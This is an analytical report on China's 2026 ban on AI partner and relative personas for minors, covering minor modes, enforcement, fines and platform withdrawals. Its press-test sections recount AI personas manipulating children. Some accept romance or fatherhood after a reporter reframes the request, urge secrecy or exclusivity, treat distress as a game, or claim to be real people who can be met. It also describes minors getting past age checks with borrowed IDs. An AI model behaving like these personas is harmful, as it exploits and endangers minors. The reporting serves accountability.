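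Some companies rely on children to involve a guardian. Alibaba's *千问产品儿童个人信息保护规则* (2025), which covers children's data in its assistant Qwen, asks children to read it with a guardian and get the guardian's consent before using the product. MiniMax's *最终用户许可协议（EULA）*, the agreement for its developer platform, similarly tells users under 18 to read it with a guardian. A 10-year-old is unlikely to read legal documents before using an app.

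Platforms would do better to ask for a date of birth before collecting anything else and, if the answer is under 14, to wait for a parent's consent before continuing. They would then process very little data before getting consent. This doesn't catch children who lie about their age, and it can't work for age inference, which requires conversations to analyse. If a model estimates after three weeks that a user is 12, the company has already processed three weeks of a child's private conversations without a guardian's consent.

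The company would then presumably have to find a guardian quickly, and delete the conversations if the guardian refused. The contact given at registration may not help, because a child who lied about their age may also have given a friend's number. Even if an adult answers, the company has to decide how much proof it needs that this person is the child's parent.

Since the end of 2025, the CAC has also required everyone who processes minors' data to report annually on their compliance audits, as does Article 17. Small companies are not exempt, according to Han Kun's *国家网信办启动未成年人个人信息保护合规审计报送* (2026). The duty applies to any company that handles minors' data, even if it did not mean to attract minors. A company that identifies 90,000 minors has to restrict and audit that many accounts, so companies still have an incentive to barely look and report that they have hardly any.

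## What can an identified minor still use?

Once a company has identified a user as a minor, it normally has to move the account into minor mode. The Measures list the controls this mode must have, but the company chooses which personas to offer, within the ban and the content rules. A 16-year-old may therefore still use an AI friend, running coach or storyteller without a parent's permission. In July 2026, however, several well-known apps offered teenagers far less.

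### The controls in Article 14

In City-Yuwa's translation, the second paragraph of Article 14 requires providers to offer safety settings that include a switch for minor mode, regular "reality reminders" and time limits. It also requires tools that let guardians receive alerts about safety risks, see an overview of the child's use, block particular personas and limit spending. These tools must suit the needs of different age groups, which the article does not define.

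Neither list contains a number. The rules for online games are much more exact. Liu notes that companies may let minors play only from 20:00 to 21:00 on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Companies that run companion apps can choose their own limits. Because Article 14 describes the time limit as an optional setting, a company could even argue that it only has to provide the setting and that a parent has to turn it on.

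The Measures don't define a reality reminder. Liu told Xinhua that when users begin to confuse virtual bonds with real ones, the system should tell them, "This is a machine, not a real person." She also thinks it should encourage them to spend more time with friends and family. In minor mode, the system must give these reminders regularly, whether or not the child seems confused.

The guardian tools give parents less information than they might expect. An overview of use could consist of hours spent and personas opened. The article does not entitle parents to read the conversations, including those in which a 15-year-old complains to an AI about them. The December 2025 draft would have required alerts in real time, but that requirement was dropped.

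Minor modes existed long before these rules. In late 2024 a CAC guide extended "youth mode" from individual apps to phones and app stores, according to the 21st Century Business Herald's *记者实测：游戏内置AI会答应和未成年人谈恋爱吗* (2026). Liu explains that the guide is meant to set one time limit for the whole device, because a child who reaches the limit in one app can open another. A child can get around a limit set by a single companion app in the same way.

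### The two reminders in Article 18

Article 18 adds two reminders for users of all ages. Some press reports merge them, although they have different triggers and different messages:

| | Dependence warning | Two-hour reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The provider finds signs of excessive dependence or addiction | Every two hours of continuous use |
| Message | An AI service generated this content | Pay attention to how long you have been using the service |
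| Form | A pop-up or something equally prominent | A pop-up or a line in the conversation |

The two-hour reminder depends only on elapsed time, while the dependence warning requires the company to assess the user. A boy who chats for ten minutes in every hour of the day may never see the reminder but could well need the warning. An adult who talks to a persona throughout a long train journey would get the reminder, but probably shouldn't get the warning.

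Neither reminder ends the conversation. Someone who chats for five hours without a break should see the two-hour reminder twice and can dismiss it both times. The article doesn't define "continuous", so it is unclear whether a short break resets the two-hour count.

何 tested the minor modes of ten apps just before the Measures took effect and found no two-hour reminder in the seven that had no time limit. Two days later, the Beijing Daily reported that apps including Maoxiang and Zhumengdao had added the reminder. It will never appear in a minor mode that closes after 40 minutes, but it may be the only time control for a child using the adult version.

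### What the companies built

The table shows what reporters found in mid-July 2026. The details for PinkTalk, a smaller companion app, come from 何, and the rest from the Beijing Daily.

| App | Time | Personas for minors | Guardians and spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhumengdao | 40 minutes a day, with a break reminder every 15 minutes | For ages 9 to 15, a few simulators, such as farming and life in the Tang dynasty | Guardian's details; at most 50 yuan per payment and 200 yuan a month |
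| Xingye | Closed from 22:00 to 06:00 | A small number, including a study persona | Guardian's name, ID number and phone number |
| Maoxiang | No limit reported | Study personas on the home page, which would not open | None reported |
| PinkTalk | No limit | 11 characters, including a male university student | None reported |
| EVE | No access | None, because the app serves only adults | A warning to guardians not to lend children a verified device |

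Zhumengdao has the most detailed system. It divides minors into three age groups: 8 and under, 9 to 15, and 16 to 18. A 13-year-old, who needs a guardian's consent under Article 14, is therefore in the same group as a 15-year-old, who does not. The company probably adapted the groups from the 2019 rules on games, which have thresholds at 8 and 16 and the same two spending caps for the middle group. The daily limit of 40 minutes allows four hours and 40 minutes a week, more than the three hours allowed for online games in a week without a public holiday.

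Xingye's mode may have had more limits than the Beijing Daily mentioned. In August, *初中生4个账号养“恋人”，情绪搭子“降智”像在收割，实测AI情感陪伴App* (2026), from the Yangcheng Evening News's news app 羊城派, described an unnamed app with the same closing hours and a similar challenge for top students. Its minor mode also limited use to two hours a day and blocked minors from searching for, creating, editing or sharing personas. They could still talk to characters built around making desserts, sugar painting and a young inventor.

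Accounts conflict on whether minors can still use personas on Maoxiang. Just Security writes that four "remain" in its minor mode: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a tutor in classical Chinese. It cites the Beijing Daily, whose reporter saw such personas on the home page but, when trying to open them, got a message that the function was not available in minor mode. The Beijing Daily is the better source on this point because its reporter tried to use them.

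Other tests suggest that what minors could use changed over time. 何's team had talked to a Maoxiang persona in minor mode shortly before the rules took effect. In August, 羊城派 found that an unnamed app with the same four subjects on its home page did offer conversations. If that app was Maoxiang, the company may have blocked everything in mid-July and reopened the study personas later.

Even if the four tutors work, they may be outside the Measures, because a persona that only explains physics would qualify for the education exclusion in Article 2. A minor mode with only such tutors has no companion, although the law allows minors to have one.

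EVE went further and excluded minors completely. Article 14 requires providers to set up a minor mode and makes no exception for adult services, so on a strict reading, EVE still needs one. But it would be odd to require a company to build a minor mode for a product that minors aren't allowed to use. The article's third paragraph also lets providers take other measures under national rules when they identify a minor, and refusing service may turn out to be one of them.

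### Spending in minor mode

A child can still see paid offers. In the minor mode of the app that resembles Xingye, 羊城派's reporter exchanged 11 messages with the inventor character and saw three offers priced in virtual currency. One was to view a card in the character's "secret space" for 350 coins, or about 3.50 yuan. A monthly cap like Zhumengdao's would allow 57 such views a month. A cap limits total spending but doesn't stop an app from using a child's curiosity about a character to sell things.

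According to the Southern Metropolis Daily's *南都AI伴侣乱象调查续* (2026), Zhumengdao said in a notice of 13 July that it did not encourage minors to spend money and would keep closing off places where they could. The company also promised to add more suitable content.

Zhang Shule, an entertainment industry analyst, wants regulators to bring personas into the anti-addiction system for games. In the Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026), Zhang proposed openly priced subscriptions for approved personas and a temporary ban on the most manipulative of the products that start free and then charge to unlock the story. For minors, these measures would be more useful than a cap alone because they would remove sales pitches from the conversation.

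### Liu Xiaochun's criticism

Liu's 2025 article describes the basic idea of a minor mode as "isolation plus restriction", in which the platform separates minors from other users and then limits what they can do. She argues that platforms restrict so much because they know too little about the children, and that they lack this information at three stages.

Platforms struggle to tailor minor mode to individual children. Many children pose as adults, which makes it hard to collect data on them as minors. Even with data, a platform may misinterpret it, and the law limits how it may profile children. Minor mode also has few users, so the platform has little reason to develop a system that learns what they like. A platform that can't tell what would suit a particular child offers less to all of them. Most use a whitelist, which admits only approved items, rather than a blacklist, which removes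 only harmful ones and leaves far more to choose from. Children then find the mode dull and leave, so the platform learns even less about them.

Liu would replace this with what she calls a "modulatory" model, in which the AI adjusts its protection to each child. It has four parts:

- The service infers from conversations which users are probably minors.
- It responds to each child's particular risks. Liu considers age a very rough guide to what a child can handle, and notes that a child who mostly plays games faces different dangers from one who mostly uses social apps.
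- It offers good material that follows the child's interests, and teaches the child to judge content instead of just blocking it.
- It gives parents a general report without the raw conversations, and lets them change settings in plain language, for example by telling the app to require a face scan before any payment.

For a companion app, this might mean that a lonely 15-year-old keeps an AI friend that gradually steers the conversation towards a school club. The service could still comply with the ban by refusing to play a partner or relative while adapting everything else to the child. Liu wrote her article before the Measures existed, so she was arguing against relying on minor modes, not against the ban.

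Liu's diagnosis is more convincing than her remedy. The diagnosis fits what reporters found in July, particularly the short lists of approved personas. But the remedy requires companies to analyse children's conversations closely and continuously, and Liu offers no trial showing that this would produce better results. She also expects companies to cooperate because young users would use a personalised service more and stay with it. That incentive is worrying in a companion app, since Articles 8 and 10 are meant to stop companies from encouraging dependence.

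方, 吴 and 杨 (2026), researchers at Beijing Normal University, also find weaknesses in the content, technology and design of minor modes. They propose giving children more freedom in stages as they grow older. Their proposal is less ambitious than Liu's model, but a company could carry it out without building a detailed profile of every child.

### Does a bare mode protect teenagers?

How much a minor loses depends a good deal on age. A nine-year-old who gets a farming simulator for 40 minutes has probably lost little, especially if a parent set up the phone. An older teenager may have lost a persona they had talked to for years. One young user told the Beijing Daily that after they chose "under 18", their old characters stopped working and disappeared from their profile, and that they could not reverse the choice.

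Zhou Qi, a pupil in the last year of lower secondary school, told 羊城派 that she had used one companion app for two years and nine months. She has one minor account and three adult ones, which she opened with her parents' and sister's ID numbers. She said the adult mode had no time limit, and that she used the app for two or three hours on school days and at least five in the holidays, without her parents' knowledge.

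Her case shows how a teenager can end up with less protection than before. On the adult accounts, she has no daily limit, and her parents get no alerts or summaries. But she was attached to the app long before July 2026, so the new restrictions can't have caused that. Her case is also little evidence of how many other pupils use adult accounts.

A minor mode with a good AI friend and more time in the evening might bring back teenagers who left because of the 40-minute limit or the dull personas. It would not bring back those who want an AI boyfriend or girlfriend, because no lawful minor mode can offer one.

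Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 teenagers are put in a bare mode with no companions, and 30 stay, 30 give up the app and 40 go back to the adult version. In a richer mode with AI friends, 60 might stay, 20 give up the app and 20 go back. Twenty fewer teenagers would use the adult version, but the number talking regularly to an AI companion would rise from 40 to 80. The extra 40 are the 30 who would have stayed in the bare mode and 10 who would have given up the app. The better choice depends on how much riskier the adult version is than an AI friend with time limits, and there is no good evidence on that yet.

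The Measures allow the richer mode. Jiang Han, a senior researcher at the Pangoal Institution, a Chinese think tank, told 羊城派 that the threshold at 14 protects younger children while respecting older minors' right to develop in a digital world. Few of the modes reporters described in July gave older teenagers much of that freedom. A whitelist of tutors is cheap and unlikely to get a company into trouble, while an AI friend for 16-year-olds needs constant supervision.

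The security assessments under Article 23 must already cover the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service. If companies also reported how many accounts were still active a month after switching to minor mode, regulators could see which designs teenagers abandon, though not how many of those teenagers had returned on adult accounts.

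## How is the ban enforced, and how did companies respond?

Enforcement starts with each provider assessing its own service and filing a report with the provincial internet regulator. App stores check that it has done so. Regulators can then inspect the company, summon its managers and penalise it. News searches up to early December 2026 found no penalty citing Article 14, but by then the providers of three of China's best-known general assistants had withdrawn the assistants' personas from adults as well as minors.

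### Assessments, app stores and inspections

Article 22 requires providers to carry out a security assessment after certain events, including the launch of a service or a new function, a major change caused by new technology, a risk to national security or the public interest, and growth to 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Provincial and national regulators can also order an assessment when they think one is necessary.

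Launching a service triggers an assessment whatever the service's size, so even a start-up with 500 users has to file one. The user thresholds are a separate trigger, although Tian Feng, who heads a Chinese AI research institute, mentioned only the thresholds when explaining the article to the Southern Metropolis Daily. The requirement is less clear for a small app that was already running on 15 July. Its operator could argue that it has neither launched a service nor reached a threshold, and the Measures contain no transitional rule that settles the point.

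Article 23 requires the assessment to cover the user figures, protections for minors, training data, and how the provider handles users in crisis and corrects problems that regulators have pointed out. In City-Yuwa's translation, neither article requires an outside assessor or official approval before launch. The articles also don't require providers to estimate how many minors their age checks miss, the figure a regulator would most need to judge whether the ban is working.

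As a second check, Article 25 requires app stores to verify that a companion app has completed its assessment and filings. If an app breaks national rules, the store must refuse to list it, attach a warning, or suspend or remove it. Removal is a serious threat to a company that depends on new users. But checking documents won't reveal that a persona has begun acting as a 13-year-old's romantic partner, and a companion that runs on an ordinary website may never go through an app store.

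Article 27 requires provincial regulators to review the assessment reports every year. If a company has not done its assessment properly, regulators set a deadline for a new one and can inspect the company on site if necessary. Article 29 lets regulators summon a company's legal representative or the main person in charge if they find a fairly serious risk or a safety incident occurs. The company must then fix the problem. Shanghai's regulator summoned Zhumengdao in this way in 2025, under earlier rules.

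### Which fines apply

Article 30 applies unless a higher law already punishes the conduct. Regulators start by issuing a warning or public criticism and ordering the provider to correct the violation by a deadline. They can also make the provider stop registering new users. If the provider refuses to correct the violation, or the case is serious, they order it to stop the service and may add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation has endangered life or health and done harm, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan.

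Under Article 30, a company that commits a minor violation of the ban and corrects it on time pays no fine. *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the lower band as the penalty for "simple violations", which makes the Measures sound stricter than they are.

Other laws have much higher fines, but they punish somewhat different conduct:

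| Conduct | Law that applies | Fine on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Offering minors a product that induces addiction | Law on the Protection of Minors, Articles 74 and 127 | 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or one to ten times the illegal income if that income is at least 1 million yuan |
| Processing the data of under-14s without a guardian's consent | Personal Information Protection Law, Articles 31 and 66 | Up to 1 million yuan for refusing to correct it; in serious cases, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |
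| Offering a minor a virtual partner or relative, with no other violation | Probably only the Measures, Article 30 | None for a minor case corrected on time; otherwise 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

To impose the penalties in the first row of the table, a regulator would have to prove that an AI boyfriend induces addiction, which is much harder than proving that the app offered him to a 15-year-old. The ban therefore makes a violation easier to prove, but the fine for breaking the ban alone is low. If the same act breaks several rules, the Administrative Penalty Law requires regulators to impose only the highest fine.

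This could change if the State Council adopts the CAC's September 2026 draft on minors' internet use. The draft would then become an administrative regulation, and any penalty it sets for inducing emotional dependence would take priority over those in the Measures.

The fines in the Measures are trivial for a large company. MiniMax runs Xingye in China and a sister app, Talkie, abroad. The two apps brought in US$18.75 million in the first nine months of 2025, or roughly US$69,000 a day, according to prospectus figures cited by the Beijing Daily. The maximum fine of 200,000 yuan is about US$30,000, less than half a day's revenue. An order to stop registering new users for a month would cost far more.

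The people who run an app can also face prosecution if it produces obscene content. China Newsweek's *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026) describes what it calls the first Chinese case in which providers of an AI service received criminal sentences over pornography. The trial court found that the main developer and operator of the app Alien Chat had written instructions that let the model produce explicit sex and violence. Because the case depended on those instructions, it would not help prosecute a company whose AI girlfriend produces no sexual content.

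### EchoMe and Shanghai

Regulators acted against companion apps in 2026, but the best-documented case came before the Measures took effect. In April and May, the Southern Metropolis Daily tested apps including EchoMe and Zhumengdao. It found sexualised characters, paid "intimate" storylines and youth modes that users could skip with one tap. On 28 May, the internet regulator in Hangzhou's Yuhang district, where EchoMe's company is based, told the newspaper it had pressed for the app's removal from stores so that the company could correct it.

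EchoMe's manager said on 1 June that a new version would send users under 18 to a youth mode and require adults to verify their identity. The app was still unavailable in app stores on 21 July. Seven weeks without new downloads is a heavier sanction than most of the fines in Article 30, and the district regulator achieved it without a published penalty. The removal came before Article 14 took effect, so it shows that regulators are willing to act on a newspaper investigation but not how they will apply the ban.

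Another app from the same tests, 喵呜小手机 ("Meow Phone"), remained available. When Southern Metropolis Daily reporters checked it again on 15 July, it had added identity checks but still listed sexualised personas, including one presented as a 16-year-old girl. The newspaper's follow-up six days later mentions no action against it.

The largest reported figure comes from Tian, who told the Southern Metropolis Daily that Shanghai's regulator had removed 14,000 non-compliant AI "agents" in total. He was commenting on the big platforms' withdrawals, not announcing an official result, and the regulator's own notice has not surfaced.

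Even if the figure is right, many of these removals may predate the Measures. Shanghai had taken down about 2,700 agents by June 2025 in a campaign that began that April, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). The campaign covered abuses including voice cloning and tools that digitally undress people. MLex's *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the city had app stores remove 54 apps and penalised three sites that refused to change. None of these figures shows how many of the agents were virtual partners or relatives, or how many minors used them.

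### The four-month campaign on minors

On 20 July 2026, five days after the Measures took effect, the CAC announced a national campaign to protect minors online. Xinhua published the notice, which divides the campaign into two phases. The first covered the summer holidays, and its targets included AI software that creates unsuitable personas and produces suggestive or vulgar content. It also targeted sellers who use AI face-swapping to teach minors how to defeat face scans, so the CAC evidently knew that some children were getting past the strictest age checks.

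The second phase deals more directly with platform design. Local regulators are to examine how minor modes verify users who enter and leave, and whether the modes contain addictive features such as paid tips for performers. They are also to check the children's sections of app stores and chat functions on children's smartwatches.

The notice does not mention virtual partners or relatives, and the only specific rules it cites are those that classify content harmful to minors. An inspector following it would look for a persona that flirts or talks sexually. An AI father that helps with homework and says good night breaks Article 14 just as clearly, but nothing in the notice would lead the inspector to look for it. The checks on leaving minor mode could still help enforce the ban, because a child would leave that mode to get back to the adult personas.

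The four months from the announcement ended around 20 November, but news searches found no published results by early December. On 2 September the Guangdong news site Southcn reported that the CAC was carrying out the second phase of a separate campaign against abuses of AI applications. No penalty under Article 14 has emerged from that campaign either. Local regulators may have issued warnings or fines that nobody reported, and the first annual reviews under Article 27 may not have taken place yet. Companies do not yet have a public case showing how regulators interpret "virtual intimate relationship" or "effective measures".

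### Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao withdraw

Tencent closed the personas in Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance announced on 3 July that it would close Doubao's on 15 July, the day the Measures took effect, and Alibaba set the same date for Qwen's. By the afternoon of 15 July, the Beijing News found, users could no longer create personas in Doubao, but existing ones still worked. ByteDance closed those shortly after seven that evening, and Alibaba closed Qwen's late that night.

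ByteDance gave Doubao's users three months to view their personas and old conversations and save copies. After 15 October, they could no longer see or restore the data in Doubao. Alibaba told Qwen's users that they would lose access to their personas and conversations as soon as the service closed.

According to the Beijing News, the notice to Doubao's users told them to save their data themselves and said they could create new personas in Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app. Someone who wanted the same AI girlfriend there would apparently have to write her biography again, and the new persona would not remember the old conversations unless the user supplied them. Sixth Tone, however, wrote that users could "migrate their data" to Maoxiang. It also reported that the data would be permanently deleted on 15 October, whereas the notice says only that Doubao would handle it under its privacy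 policy.

Adults lost personas that mattered to them. China Newsweek spoke to a woman it calls Yang Shuming, whose boyfriend died in a car accident at the end of June. She gave a persona his cloned voice, his life story and their memories. Four days after she finished it, she learned it would be shut down. She said it felt like losing him again. Another user objected that the company had removed every persona without distinguishing adults from children or harmless content from harmful content.

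### Why adults lost their personas too

ByteDance attributed the closure to a "product function adjustment" and did not mention the Measures. The timing strongly suggests that the rules played a part, especially since Alibaba chose the same date. But the explanations below come from analysts and people in the industry, and the companies have not confirmed them.

Zhang Linghan told the Southern Metropolis Daily that the platforms and their users had made too many personas to check whether each one had drifted from tool to companion, so the companies closed the whole feature to be safe. Zhu Keli, who heads a Chinese economic research institute, told the Beijing News that a platform can't review every user-made persona before it goes online.

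Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant had 5 million personas and a reviewer spent two minutes on each. The first review would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 80 people. Software could do most of it, but a filter that was right 99% of the time would still misjudge 50,000 personas. Reviewers also can't tell from an innocent-looking biography what the persona will be like after three months of conversation with a lonely user.

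This explains why keeping personas was difficult, but not why the companies took them away from verified adults. They could have required an ID number for the persona feature alone, as some companion apps did. China Newsweek also describes a user whose AI "older sister" turned colder in April and began refusing hugs because the user was too young. If the platform made that change, as the user suspected, it already had some way to restrict a persona without shutting it down.

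Part of the answer may be that providers also have duties toward verified adults. They must collect an emergency contact for each adult user, respond if the user is in crisis, warn them about dependence and avoid manipulating them. A provider that proved every user was over 18 would solve the Article 14 problem but still have these duties.

Money is probably the other part of the explanation. People in the industry told China Newsweek that personas had relatively few users at the large companies and were not central to their AI plans, so the extra cost and risk weren't worthwhile. Li Di, who runs the AI company Nextie, estimated that most emotional companion products spend ten times as much on computing as they can expect to earn. Li said some make up the difference by using adult conversation to turn free users into paying ones.

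ByteDance is still in the AI companion business. It directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, a separate companion app. Zhu calls this risk isolation. A violation in Maoxiang is less likely to disrupt the main assistant, and ByteDance can build age checks and reviews for that app alone. Tian expects this arrangement to become standard. However, because the personas are now in an app built for companionship, ByteDance can no longer describe companionship as a minor feature.

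### The companies that stayed

Companies that offer only AI companions would have to close if they withdrew them. MoMood suspended its whole service on 21 May to make it comply with the rules. By mid-July it was running again. It checked adults' ID, required minors to enter a guardian's details, and offered minors only English practice or a persona for managing emotions. Other small apps reviewed their characters again, and some personas stopped replying because their past conversations contained too much sensitive material.

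Bai Runxuan, an analyst at the Chinese consultancy CCID, told 钟 that compliance costs would rise and some companies would not survive the first adjustment. Bai said the pressure would push the rest to compete on their products instead of on traffic. Large companion apps can spread the cost of an assessment and round-the-clock crisis monitoring over millions of users. An app with 20,000 users must meet most of the same duties, so the rules may leave fewer, larger companies in the market, even though the fines have little effect on those companies.

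On 15 July the Beijing News found 344 complaints about personas on a consumer complaints site. One came from a self-described minor who had paid to unlock a user-made companion. The complaint said the app had restricted all its romantic characters and kept forcing changes to this one without notice, and that there was no customer service to contact. If the user was a minor and the companion was a virtual partner, the company had to stop offering it. Article 20 requires advance notice only when a provider ends a service, and the Measures do not provide for refunds.

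Complaints could also alert regulators to violations missing from the paperwork, such as an AI boyfriend that a parent may see but an annual report omits. Article 21 requires every provider to run a working complaint channel. When the Beijing Daily's reporter called the number Xingye published for reporting harmful content, a recording said the line was out of service.

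## Has the ban kept minors away from AI partners?

The ban has not completely kept minors away from AI partners. Between July and September 2026, reporters could still reach romantic personas on most of the companion apps they tested, and in some apps a persona would play a partner even in minor mode. These tests show gaps in particular products, but no figures have surfaced on how many minors had an AI partner before 15 July or how many have one now. The closest evidence on how young people respond to such a rule comes from China's earlier limits on online games.

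### The press tests

Four newspapers published tests in which their reporters signed up as new users and, in some cases, told the persona that they were children. The last and shortest report came from the Fujian Daily, whose reporter downloaded several apps at random.

| Published | Newspaper and apps | Age checks | Minor mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July | Southern Metropolis Daily, ten named apps | Two apps checked identity | All ten had one, but none fully blocked intimate role-play |
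| 16 and 17 July | Beijing Daily, at least five apps | EVE and MoMood required ID; Zhumengdao, Maoxiang and Xingye let new users start without it | Stricter limits than before; no romance test reported |
| 24 August | Beijing News, eight unnamed apps | Six let users skip minor mode; two required an ID number but no face scan | A character in one app flirted with the reporter |
| 14 September | Fujian Daily, "several" unnamed apps | Some asked about age only after obvious keywords; others showed a notice that users could dismiss | No test reported |

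The Southern Metropolis Daily published its results the day before the Measures took effect, so nothing it found breached Article 14 at the time. The July and August counts can't show whether apps improved, because the Beijing News did not name its eight apps. The Yangcheng Evening News's 羊城派 carried the same August investigation, so the two articles count as one test.

The one sign of improvement is that ByteDance may have tightened the age check on Maoxiang. On 16 July, a new user could start chatting on the app without proving their age. In August, the Beijing News described an unnamed app that required an ID number before it opened the adult version. That app's minor mode had tutors similar to Maoxiang's. If it was Maoxiang, the change came within about a month.

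The tests found three failures. Some apps don't detect that a user is a minor, some let minors verify their age with an adult's identity, and some allow the banned relationships even in minor mode. Better age checks would help with the first two but not the third.

### Minors the apps did not identify

Eight of the ten apps in the Southern Metropolis Daily's test relied on a pop-up suggesting minor mode. Most of them let users in with a code sent to their phone and did not ask for an age, a guardian or an emergency contact, details the Measures would require from the next day. One app, Pengpeng, did not require an account.

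In August, the Beijing News found an app in which the lowest age a user could enter was 18. An app like that records every child as an adult, so its operator could report having no underage users.

Some apps looked for signs of age in the conversation but responded differently. When a reporter told a persona on Zhumengdao that they were a 12-year-old pupil, the app immediately asked them to confirm their age and verify their identity. On Maoxiang, a reporter who claimed to be 13 got a warning that the user might be a minor, but could close it and carry on without proving their age, according to the Beijing Daily. One user had received the same warning after mentioning their height and growing taller.

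Two months later, the Fujian Daily found apps that asked about age only when the user gave an obvious clue, such as mentioning homework. This check would miss a teenager who never talks about school with an AI boyfriend.

### Borrowed identities and the pupil with four accounts

The two apps in the August test that required an ID number did not scan the user's face, so a minor who knew a relative's details could enter the adult version. The Beijing Daily reported that young users on social media were discussing their parents' ID cards and hoping that apps would not introduce face scans. Their posts show that some minors know about this loophole, but not how many use it.

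The best-described case is Zhou Qi, the pupil with one minor account and three adult ones on the same app. She told the Beijing News that she keeps different characters on different accounts. She borrowed her relatives' ID numbers when the app began requiring verification, and said her parents would stop her if they knew.

The ID check did not stop Zhou Qi from talking to the personas. She said she had become emotionally dependent on them and could hardly find a friend or "lover" in real life who understood her as well. Her conversations with a favourite character often ran to more than a thousand messages, and she had spent nearly 300 yuan on monthly passes.

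One reported case can't show how common such accounts are. Reporters look for striking stories, so they would have been less likely to choose a teenager who gave up her AI boyfriend in July. But Zhou Qi's case shows a problem with using company data to measure the ban's success. If the app counts accounts by registered age, she appears as one minor and three adults. A fall in the number of minors registered on an app could therefore mean that they had left or that they had borrowed an ID.

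Her account also shows why a single test of an app may not reflect every user's experience. She said her version required identity verification, but the reporter who tested the same app could log in with a phone number and never had to verify. The company may have been introducing the check gradually or applying it only to accounts that looked suspicious.

### Partners and relatives inside minor mode

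The third failure is the hardest for a company to excuse, because the company already treats a user in minor mode as a child. The Southern Metropolis Daily asked personas in this mode to act as parents, siblings and romantic partners. Donut (甜甜圈), Yuni Neko and Youguang refused to provide a parent. A Maoxiang persona agreed to be the reporter's father and said the child should share private thoughts only with him from then on. Several apps that refused to provide a parent readily provided an older brother or sister.

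On Zhumengdao, a persona called the "praise simulator" hesitated when the reporter asked it to be their partner, but later accepted. It then told the reporter to announce the relationship to everyone and swear not to fall for anyone else. Two days after the newspaper published this, the Beijing Daily listed the praise simulator among the few personas that Zhumengdao offered to children aged 9 to 15. The company may have corrected the persona's behaviour in the meantime, but limiting children to a few approved personas protects them only if someone has tested those personas properly.

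Many of the refusals lasted only one exchange, because the apps complied once the reporter changed the story. Even when the user had earlier said they were a minor, no app ended such a story for that reason. The filters seem to have checked each request separately, while the ban concerns a relationship that develops over many messages.

The August test is the clearest evidence from after the Measures took effect. In one app's minor mode, the Beijing News reporter approached a young inventor character as a lover. The character resisted only half-heartedly, flirted and called the reporter "husband". One short exchange may not amount to a "service of virtual intimate relationship", but a regulator would have good reason to check what happens if a child keeps returning to the character.

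It is technically possible for AI characters to refuse romance with minors. In June, the 21st Century Business Herald reported that researchers from its media group had tested the AI characters in two mobile games, *Peacekeeper Elite* and *Where Winds Meet*. They looked at how the characters responded to a minor who wanted romance or expressed extreme distress, and judged both games' responses fairly reasonable. Refusing is easier for a game, which doesn't depend on romance, than for a companion app, which makes its money from characters that go along with the user.

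### Distressed users and usage reminders

The July test also covered how the apps responded when a user in minor mode seemed to be in serious distress. The Southern Metropolis Daily found that only Zhumengdao automatically displayed a 24-hour psychological helpline and other information on getting help. The other nine offered simple comfort. In Yuni Neko, the character's reply included a private thought that the user was only saying this to see whether the character would panic. That is a bad response to anyone in distress, especially a child, because it treats a request for help as a game.

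Most apps did better when the reporter said they wanted to talk only to the AI. They encouraged the user to stay in touch with parents and friends. But a talkmaker character agreed to keep the user company, and Zhumengdao's praise simulator said it was pleased to be the "only one". Zhumengdao thus had the best response to a crisis and one of the worst to a child withdrawing from others. Companies apparently fix these problems one at a time, so a good result on one test is weak evidence that an app will do well on another.

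Reporters also asked personas to chat all night and not remind them to sleep. Youguang and Yuni Neko agreed to stay until daybreak. Usage reminders appeared only in the three apps that limited minors' time. This finding is weaker than the one on helplines, because the newspaper does not state how long its reporters chatted without a break, and a two-hour reminder would not appear in a shorter chat.

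Several personas did not make clear that they were machines. When asked whether they were real and could meet, some stayed in character and named a place, such as a dance troupe's rehearsal room or the area near a university. A ten-year-old might go there, though an adult would probably understand the invitation as fiction. On 17 July, the Beijing Daily reported that it had tried dozens of personas and found their AI labels in small, pale grey text that was nearly invisible against the background.

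### What the tests cannot measure

A test can show that a named app let a particular user do something on a particular day, and one clear failure is enough for a regulator to justify an inspection. But tests don't measure how many minors use the loophole, how long they stay or how many stopped when the rules changed. Most children may never try to get in, even if a determined reporter can get into every app.

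The newspapers tested companion apps, where failures were most likely to matter, but did not measure how many teenagers had used personas on Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao before those assistants removed them. Some of those teenagers probably never looked for a replacement. Tests of the remaining apps would not detect them, though they may be the largest group that the ban has kept away from AI partners.

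To measure the change, researchers would have to ask similar groups of minors the same questions before and after July 2026. Repeating the 2025 survey that Xinhua cited would not show whether fewer children had AI partners, because its published questions were about AI in general. Researchers could use an anonymous survey to ask separately about AI partners, virtual relatives and borrowed accounts, though some children would hide these things.

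### Moving to other apps

When Doubao and Qwen closed their personas, users began to discuss where to go and how to recreate their characters, and rival companies bought advertisements to attract them. The Beijing Daily named Maoxiang, Xingye, Zhumengdao and Yuni Neko as the most discussed destinations. The first three had let the paper's reporter start without ID. Yuni Neko had played a lover in minor mode after a change of story in the Southern Metropolis Daily's test.

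The newspaper gave no numbers, and most of the users in these discussions may have been adults. But any minors among them were moving from general assistants to apps built around emotional attachment, so the closures could have made things worse for them. Children who had used a persona only out of curiosity may have stopped.

There is also no data on whether minors moved to smaller apps. Several little-known apps had almost no checks in the July test, which gives some reason for concern, although talkmaker was one of the two apps that verified identity. Outside the apps, Fujian's consumer council found "AI lover" services on online platforms, ranging from scripted romance and daily chat to companion robots, at prices from a few yuan to several hundred, the Fujian Daily reported. Small sellers are harder for regulators to watch than five large apps because they can disappear and return under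 another name.

### What happened when China limited gaming

China has restricted minors' online gaming since 2019, at first to 90 minutes on most days and since September 2021 to one hour on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. In November 2022, a government-run industry body declared minors' gaming addiction "basically resolved", according to The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (2022). It cited a finding that more than 75% of young gamers played for less than three hours a week, a modest rise from about 68% the year before. Roughly a quarter still played for three hours or more, and three hours is about the legal maximum.

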